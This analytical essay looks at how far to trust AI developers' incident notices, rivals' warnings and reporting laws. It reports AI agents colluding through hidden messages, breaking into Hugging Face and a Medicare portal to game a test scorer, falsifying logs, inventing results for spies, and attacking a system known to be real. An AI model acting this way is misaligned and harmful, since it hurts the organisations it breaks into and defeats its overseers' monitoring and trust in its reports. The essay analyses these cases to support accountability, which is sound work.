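In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

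Some readers did suspect that this notice was marketing. The spies were mainly at fault, and Anthropic came across as having caught them and as having a product good enough for a state to misuse. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their systems. Without these, outsiders could not confirm the story or check whether the same group had attacked their own systems.

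Anthropic soon corrected its statement that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, saying it had meant thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The correction did not address the complaint about evidence. But a company can keep such traces out of a public report and still show them to the authorities, as it can with the prompts for a jailbreak. Anthropic said it had worked with the authorities and notified affected organisations, so officials may have had better evidence than the public.

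The report also said that Claude had often exaggerated its results to the spies and had sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. An advertisement would have left this out, so its inclusion makes the account somewhat more believable, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

### What outsiders added about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is much better documented because the victim had its own records. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that an intruder had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data were affected. On July 20, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials in response to the break-in.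 In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as how OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. This strongly supports the core of OpenAI's admission, but it also means that OpenAI could hardly have hidden its role for long. Even a secretive company would probably have admitted its role at that point, so the fact that OpenAI told the public within a day of finding out is weak evidence that it is generally candid.

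OpenAI (2026) published the first notice on July 21 and described its findings as preliminary. It said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking. It also said its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally".

On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report that made the company look considerably worse. Its agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal server since May, although they were supposed to work separately. Around May 26 an OpenAI team noticed some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 an alert led staff to the hacking test, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken over the server, so they shut it down and made repairs. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

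Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. None of these details appeared in the first notice.

On the same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own findings. Three of their researchers had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

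They also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the answer to any task in the test. But some tasks were impossible to solve honestly, and the agents wrongly believed an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

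An official who relied on the July notice might have concluded that the problem was a badly guarded answer sheet. The later explanation is more worrying, because the agents were trying to deceive their testers.

Hugging Face could not have supplied this correction, because its records could show what the agents did, but the best evidence of why they did it was in their written reasoning, which OpenAI held. In July Hugging Face published a detailed account of the break-in, and Fortune (2026) quoted one of its employees, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune still thought that the agents had been looking for answers.

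Wijk and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI had given them everything. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had chosen itself. When they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. To hide an agent from this check, a company would have had to remove both the agent's transcript and its messages.

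### How independent the investigation was

The outside investigation had important limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims, so the history of ignored alerts still depends on OpenAI's own account.

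OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the findings. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They admit that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but the report may be more polite than it would otherwise have been.

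The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious.

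A developer's notice of an incident depends on its logs, and in this case the logs were not entirely reliable. The agents whose actions they recorded had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. The investigators found no sign of successful larger alterations.

According to The Decoder, METR has listed what a thorough investigation would need, including the ability to run the models involved, staff interviews, complete transcripts and a way to search the training data. In this case the investigators interviewed nine researchers and got most of the relevant transcripts, but they could not run the model that led the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it and told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

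Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions it had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's account, which contained code and other evidence. OpenAI did not answer her question about the instructions.

Together, the three accounts make the main facts about the attack hard to doubt. Hugging Face saw it from the outside, OpenAI admitted it, and the METR and Redwood investigators read the agents' reasoning. There is much less evidence about what OpenAI's managers knew before July and what they did about it, because nobody outside the company has publicly examined that.

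### Whether one notice led others to look

OpenAI's notice led at least one competitor to search its own records. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began its review because of the Hugging Face attack, starting on July 23, two days after OpenAI's notice. It searched 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations across six of them. The models had been taking hacking tests run with an outside partner, and the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

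The timing fits this account, and Anthropic gains nothing by crediting a competitor. The earliest of these break-ins had gone unnoticed since April, so it is hard to see why else the company would have started such a search that week.

The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent without anyone finding out. Its notice is therefore better evidence of candour than OpenAI's.

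It was also a convenient time for Anthropic to disclose its incidents, because the public was already angry with OpenAI and Anthropic could describe its own incidents as milder. Its post lists several differences, including that OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, while Claude used an open connection. Anthropic describes its own case as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values.

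Anthropic's interpretation deserves more doubt than the facts it reported. It had told its models that they had no internet access, which excuses some of what they did. But in all four runs against one of the victims, the older model Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and kept attacking. Anthropic reported this itself, so readers can use its own evidence to dispute its conclusion. It also said it was discussing an outside review with METR.

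OpenAI also reviewed its own records after the Hugging Face attack and found the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It said the review was costing more than $500,000 a day and covered about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

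A company that searches this hard will look worse than one that doesn't, because it will have more to report. So the number of notices a developer sends is a poor guide to how dangerous its agents are. A better question for a developer with nothing to report is how thoroughly it has looked. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, gave a useful answer in October, when he told Australian parliamentarians that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no break-ins like OpenAI's, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The parliamentarians still had to take his word for the number and the quality of the search.

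### The Medicare notice

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and read some files that were not public. Neither OpenAI nor the government found any sign that it had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12. At 2.42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security problems. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the afternoon of September 11.

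The subject of OpenAI's email was a "security vulnerability". OpenAI also explained in it that one of its models had got into the server and read internal files, and offered supporting evidence. But the staff handled it as a weakness in an old website, which is routine for a security team. They started checking on Monday, September 14, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, rated the incident as low in impact and took the portal offline that evening. They briefed the responsible minister's advisers on Thursday. The prime minister's office heard on Saturday, nine days after OpenAI's email.

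Services Australia seems to have believed the notice once it had confirmed the weakness. Its staff doubted only whether the notice was complete, and they kept searching their logs to check that the agent had done nothing beyond what OpenAI had described.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on September 24. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that the way it did so was "unacceptable", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese and his deputy, Richard Marles, emphasised that the harm was small. They were as angry about OpenAI's behaviour afterwards as about the break-in itself.

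HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI's security team had known about the break-in for at least three weeks by then, which makes the delay look worse. Altman may not have known, but in that case the company had not told him about an intrusion into a government website before he met that government's deputy leader.

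The government was responsible for part of the public's wait. Nobody at the agency saw the email for a day and a half, and on September 18 its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. This was reasonable, since an agency needs time to fix a security hole before attackers hear of it. But the notice's recipients also preferred to understand the facts before they spoke, which was OpenAI's excuse too.

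### What the delay should do to belief

Suppose an official weighing such a notice thinks the developer is equally likely to be forthcoming or guarded. A forthcoming developer reports 90 percent of the break-ins that the victim hasn't noticed. Of its notices, 10 percent take more than four weeks to arrive and 10 percent leave out something important. A guarded developer reports 30 percent of such break-ins. Of its notices, 50 percent take more than four weeks and 60 percent leave out something important.

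| What the official knows | Chance that the developer is forthcoming | Chance that the notice leaves out something important |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reported a break-in that nobody had noticed | 75% | 23% |
| It did so within four weeks | 84% | 18% |
| It took longer than four weeks | 38% | 41% |

The delay doesn't make her doubt that the break-in happened. It more than doubles the chance that she is missing part of the story, so she has much more reason to search her own logs and to ask for the developer's. A late notice is still better evidence of good faith than silence. In this example, a developer that says nothing about an unnoticed break-in it has found is only 13 percent likely to be forthcoming. (The official never gets to make that calculation, because she doesn't know that there was a break-in.)

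How much an official can infer from a late notice depends on how often honest companies are also late. OpenAI was searching through an enormous number of records and had never had to send this kind of notice to a foreign government. If honest companies in that position took more than four weeks half of the time, as guarded companies do, the delay would not help the official judge which kind of company OpenAI was. That excuse for delay becomes weaker with each incident, as companies gain experience.

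### The hearing of October 6

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his appearance before an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 with an apology. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited to tell those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". When asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers, he said its staff had seen the matter as technical and had looked for technical people to tell.

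He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. This was in the company's favour, but it also shows how much the government depends on developers to report themselves.

Kwon's new rule has a drawback. A company that reports early will get some things wrong, as OpenAI did in July about why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and people may take its later corrections as evidence of a cover-up. OpenAI reduced this risk by calling its findings preliminary and adding dated updates. The risk is worth taking when the victim can use the information at once. Services Australia, for example, could take the portal offline without knowing why the agent had broken in.

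There is some evidence that OpenAI changed its practice. Kwon said that the week before, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours, and that it now monitors models in training as they work. It was also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. But the public was already watching closely, so even a secretive company would have reported as quickly. A better test will be how soon OpenAI reports a minor incident once public attention has moved on. Rather than rely on goodwill, the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation in November to make such reports compulsory within a set time, as Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports.

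### The warnings from OpenAI's own staff

A week before the hearing, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attacks, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Reporters saw the messages. The employees said the company added no new security measures. Independent security researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first ignored flaws they found in its systems.

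A version of the article in The Straits Times, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, includes an AI-generated summary of OpenAI's reply. In the summary, the company claims that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. This general assurance doesn't explain why the executives answered as they did.

The employees were right, at least in outline, that the monitoring was too weak. OpenAI then went a week without noticing that its agents had broken into another company. It is less clear whether the executives disbelieved the warning. They may have agreed that the monitoring was poor but decided that a delay would be worse. According to the newspaper, they responded by talking about release dates, which suggests that they were weighing the drawbacks of a delay more than disputing the facts.

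OpenAI wrote in August that some early signals could have triggered a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight", and that its incident leaders had not grasped what the agents' messages meant. Both statements can be literally true, and these emails don't contradict anything in OpenAI's technical account of the attack. But the statements give the impression that nobody had warned the company, and readers could not correct that impression for a month, since the newspaper says that the exchanges had not been reported before.

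Others had already become more sceptical of developers. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters on September 29 that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, so he is not obviously hostile to the companies.

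The emails suggest that an official who receives OpenAI's next notice should ask when anyone at the company first raised the problem and who decided what to do about it. A notice usually gives the date when the company discovered an incident, which can mean the date when its security team confirmed it. In both of OpenAI's cases, employees had noticed problems before then. Staff had seen agents misbehaving weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and two employees had questioned the monitoring months before.

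## How rival firms and rival states treat each other's warnings

AI developers and governments also receive warnings from their rivals. A developer that takes a competitor's warning seriously may postpone a launch or pay for more tests, and either would help the competitor. The developer therefore has more reason to doubt the warning than an official would, because an official doesn't lose sales by being cautious.

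But competitors also share some dangers. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that two weeks after the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 government-approved organisations, at the government's request. OpenAI said the limit was temporary and that it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. Nobody has shown that the Fable 5 affair caused this request, but officials' alarm about one company's model probably affected how they treated the next.

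A developer can check a competitor's report of a jailbreak by trying the jailbreak on its own models, and repairing its safeguards costs fairly little. It has no such test for a competitor's warning that the whole industry is moving too fast, and acting on that warning could mean months of lost sales.

### Why competitors share bad news, or don't

Economists worked on a similar problem when the US government began encouraging companies to tell each other about weaknesses in their computer systems. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that companies can reach the same level of security for less money by sharing this information. But each company is tempted to use the others' findings and keep its own to itself.

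Suppose two developers each search for jailbreaks, which lowers each one's payoff by 4, and each finds one. Repairing a jailbreak adds 6 to a developer's payoff, and sharing one subtracts 1 from the sender's because its competitor's product becomes safer. If both share, each ends up with 7 (two repairs worth 12, minus 4 and 1). If neither shares, each ends up with 2. If only one shares, it gets 1 and the other gets 8. Each developer does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 unless something penalises silence.

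Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more optimistic about sharing between fierce competitors. In their model, better security attracts customers and eases price competition, so sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes. It is also worth more to larger companies. Leading AI models are close substitutes and their developers are large, so if the model applies, these developers should gain a good deal from telling each other about weaknesses.

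Both papers examine whether companies will share information that improves the receiver's product, and both assume that the information is true. That assumption is less safe for a warning to sell less, because a competitor would want to send it whether or not it was true.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main private channel that developers share. It is a non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's AI company and all Chinese developers are outside it. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the voluntary agreement that members signed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses, attempts by outsiders to break into or manipulate models, and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons, hacking and acting autonomously.

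The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) states that members may use shared information only for safety and security, for instance to strengthen safeguards or prepare for incidents. If members keep to this rule, a sender can safely include details that make a report easier to check. Confidentiality also removes one reason to doubt a warning, because the sender gains no publicity from it, though the sender might still want to slow a competitor down.

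The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer (*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). The Forum has an interest in calling its own scheme a success. Its public updates include no count of exchanges and no example of a member believing or doubting another's warning.

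Two events in 2026 suggest that the channel has limits. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the White House within days. OpenAI's staff noticed agents misbehaving weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public notice. If OpenAI had privately notified the other members earlier, that did not prompt Anthropic to search.

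The Forum says that sharing information loses its value if members fear penalties, lawsuits or losing out to competitors. In June its director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies can share under competition law and export controls (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). So companies' lawyers may hesitate to let them share even reports of jailbreaks.

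### What rivals said about Mythos Preview and what they did

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos Preview. In Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he grants that some of the safety concerns are real but compares Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million. (The figure may come from the free use that Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners.)

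OpenAI then restricted a similar model of its own. In May it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, and a source told Axios that the model was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI's system had several tiers and was broader than Anthropic's (The Decoder, *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*). A June update scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent (Axios, *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026).

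OpenAI's programme of restricted access for defenders does not show that Altman privately believed the warning he mocked. Meserole testified that the programme dates from February 5, two months before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI had also tested its own models and could have recognised the danger without Anthropic's help. It had a commercial motive too, since approved security companies will pay for a less guarded model.

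Copying a competitor's restrictions on hacking models is weak evidence that a developer believes the competitor's warning, because customers or officials may want the restrictions anyway. Suppose that 90 percent of developers that believe the warning restrict their own hacking models, and that 80 percent of those that doubt it do the same. An observer who first thought there was a 50 percent chance that a developer believed the warning should raise that to only 53 percent after seeing it impose restrictions.

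Joining Glasswing is also weak evidence that a firm believed the warning about Mythos. Coinlive names Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among the organisations with access to the model. Amazon and Microsoft build AI models themselves, and would have wanted an early look at a competitor's best work even if they thought Mythos was ordinary. Their spending on repairing the flaws it found would be better evidence.

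Altman's words are weak evidence of disbelief for much the same reason, since he had a competing product to sell. His argument later caught up with his own company. In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

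Meserole told Congress that Mythos was in line with long-term trends and should not have come as a surprise. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best models would score 87 percent on a well-known programming test by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93 percent. Google had announced in August 2025 that its Big Sleep agent had found 20 previously unknown software flaws. UK AISI found faster progress in its hacking tests than it had forecast, so Mythos may have been closer to the trend in programming than in hacking. Still, a competitor that followed these results had good reason to believe the core of Anthropic's warning, even if it disliked how Anthropic presented it.

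### The September call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a much broader warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that developers in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments eventually cooperate internationally.

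| Who answered | What he said | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, and promised to admit evaluators too | A slower race could preserve OpenAI's lead |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Thought the direction was correct | A slower race could help Google catch up |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic |
| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | Called the plan "a cartel by any other name" | Competes with much larger developers |
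| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "Run as fast as you can" | Sells the chips that developers train on |

The Indian Express reported most of these replies. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* describes Musk's dealings with Anthropic, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) repeats Huang's advice as reported in the Guardian.

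The motives in the last column don't prove that anyone was insincere. Such motives are too easy to find, since one can argue that a slowdown helps both a leader and a follower. But if each man would probably have said the same thing without believing it, an outsider can learn little from his words.

Musk soon qualified his endorsement, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Altman told Fortune that going public in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given concerns about safety. His statement may have changed OpenAI's plans little, because its finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027 (IBTimes Australia).

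The promise to admit evaluators was more concrete, because outsiders could see whether a company kept it. Amodei offered them desks, badges, laptops and permissions "mostly comparable" to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. By December the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had both let evaluators in but had not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

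The companies kept releasing new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The companies could have done much of the training before September, so these releases don't show that they had changed their minds. It matters more whether they slowed the training of later models, which outsiders can't see.

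On November 30 Anthropic announced such a delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 others. After training a model that advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

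Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. But it accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Competitors can therefore be fairly sure that Anthropic delayed something, but they don't know how much the delay hurt it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

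To make the pace more visible, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time, and asked other developers to do the same. If they did, others could check a company's claim to have slowed down against its own figures, provided that the figures were honest.

### Believing the warning and racing anyway

A developer can believe Amodei's warning and still not slow down. Suppose that five developers would each lose 100 in an AI disaster, and that each one that slows down loses 3 in sales and lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. A developer that slows down alone reduces its expected loss from a disaster by 1 but loses 3 in sales, so it keeps going. If all five slow down, each reduces its expected loss by 5 and loses 3 in sales, so all of them are better off.

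A developer that thinks Amodei exaggerates the danger by a factor of two would refuse to join a joint slowdown, because the slowdown would save it only 2.5. A firm agreement would therefore show which developers believe the warning, unlike their behaviour on their own.

US competition law makes it hard to offer such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and that courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint pause could look like such a deal. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety as one. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

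Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the scheme carries little legal risk but has little effect. If they promise to notify each other, check compliance and punish defectors, the scheme may work, but the promises are evidence of an unlawful agreement. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused.

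Competition law gives developers a respectable excuse for not agreeing to a pause. David Sacks told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", but their lawyers may advise against such an agreement. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one to begin, which is true of admitting evaluators but much less clearly true of a joint pause. Existing legal protections for joint research cover such agreements only in part, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies that fear an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. Their fear is reasonable, since companies that wanted to divide a market among themselves would also cite safety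 as their reason for cooperating.

### Warnings between rival states

Competition law doesn't stop governments from agreeing with each other, but they have more reason to distrust each other than firms do. Patell and Guest, who studied how the United States could promise its adversaries restraint with AI, regard private diplomatic assurances as a standard case of cheap talk. They think regular contact still provides some evidence of what a government wants.

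Gestures that require a large sacrifice may not help either. A peaceful state and an aggressive one both want to avoid an attack while they build powerful AI, but the aggressive one also expects to dominate its rivals later. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 10 to both states, and later domination is worth another 40 to the aggressive one. Either state would give up 5 for a gesture that prevented an attack, but only the aggressive one would give up 20. Patell and Guest conclude that a sacrifice is poorly suited to showing restraint if the state bears it whatever it does later.

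The adversary would also find an assurance very hard to check, because it would need to know that the AI systems it has heard of are harmless and that no secret ones exist. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

A warning is in some ways easier to believe than an assurance of restraint. It describes a danger that exists now, so a later change of government can't make it false the way it could undo a promise. A single reproducible example can also support a warning, while no number of examples can prove that a rival has no secret systems. But a warning is usually meant to make a rival slow down, whereas an assurance is meant to let it relax. A state that wanted to win the race would therefore have a reason to send a warning whether or not it was true.

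Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay show how strong this suspicion can be. The state-run Global Times called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei runs a private company that has fought the US government in court, but Chinese readers may not distinguish the company from the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

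The suspicion also has some basis in what Amodei wrote. In his September essay, he gave the danger of leaving AI to "authoritarian powers" as a reason to keep building it. In his second essay, according to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and he supports three bills for that purpose. A Chinese official could accept Amodei's account of the danger and still conclude that he wanted China to bear more of the burden of avoiding it.

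President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated (NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*). This could make a private warning from his government more believable. Officials who play down the danger in public would be unlikely to contradict their own president by telling Beijing that a particular model was out of control unless they had good reason.

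The United States and China now have a place to exchange warnings about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference in names may be trivial, but it could mean that the two governments disagree about which dangers they have agreed to discuss.

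It is sensible for rivals to start by warning each other about incidents, because the receiver can often check part of the notice. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese ministry's computers, and Washington reports the break-in, adding that nobody ordered it. The ministry can look for the break-in in its own logs, but it has no similar way to check whether anybody ordered it. That part of the notice is an assurance about intentions, with all the difficulties that Patell and Guest describe.

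If a government's AI broke into a rival state's systems by accident, an early warning to the rival would be good evidence that the government hadn't ordered it, because a government behind a secret attack would have little reason to confess before the victim noticed. A warning that arrives after the victim has found the intrusion is much weaker evidence, because a government caught spying would also blame a runaway AI.

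## What reporting rules do to make notices believable

Nearly everyone who sent a warning or notice in the cases so far chose to send it, so the receiver had to ask what the sender hoped to gain. Reporting rules can reduce that suspicion, because a report that a developer has to make is no longer a sign of an ulterior motive. Penalties make lying riskier, access for testers lets officials check a claim, and confidentiality makes it easier to admit something embarrassing.

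### What a duty to report does to belief

The official in the earlier examples thought 5 percent of new models were dangerous, and a voluntary warning from an unfamiliar developer raised her estimate to only 9.8 percent. Suppose a law now requires every developer to run the same test on every new model and report each positive result. If the test is as accurate as the laboratory test described earlier, a report raises her estimate to 49 percent. She doesn't need to know whether the developer is candid or promotional, because both kinds have to report in the same circumstances.

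Some developers would break such a law. If half of them hid their positive results, a reported model would still have a 49 percent chance of being dangerous, because the hidden results would include true and false positives in the same proportion as the reported ones. Evasion would do the most harm by making officials too relaxed about models without a report. Such a model has a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous if all developers comply, and a 2.9 percent chance if half of them hide their positive results.

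A duty to report also makes it harder for an official to judge which companies to trust. If the law had required Anthropic's notice about its break-ins, she could not have told whether the company was being candid or was afraid of a fine.

No current rule combines a common test with a duty to report. The US executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a common test of hacking ability, but developers can decline it. California requires developers to report but leaves the testing to them.

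### Who must report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, Kodama and Chen (2026) compare these laws with the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

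| Rule | Who reports | What, and to whom | How fast | Protection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Critical safety incidents, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exemption from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation, only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
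| **RAISE Act**, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | Safety incidents, to New York State | 72 hours | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| **EU AI Act**, Articles 52, 55 and 101 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Notice that a model meets the computing threshold, to the Commission; serious incidents, to the AI Office | Two weeks for the notice, "without undue delay" for incidents | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
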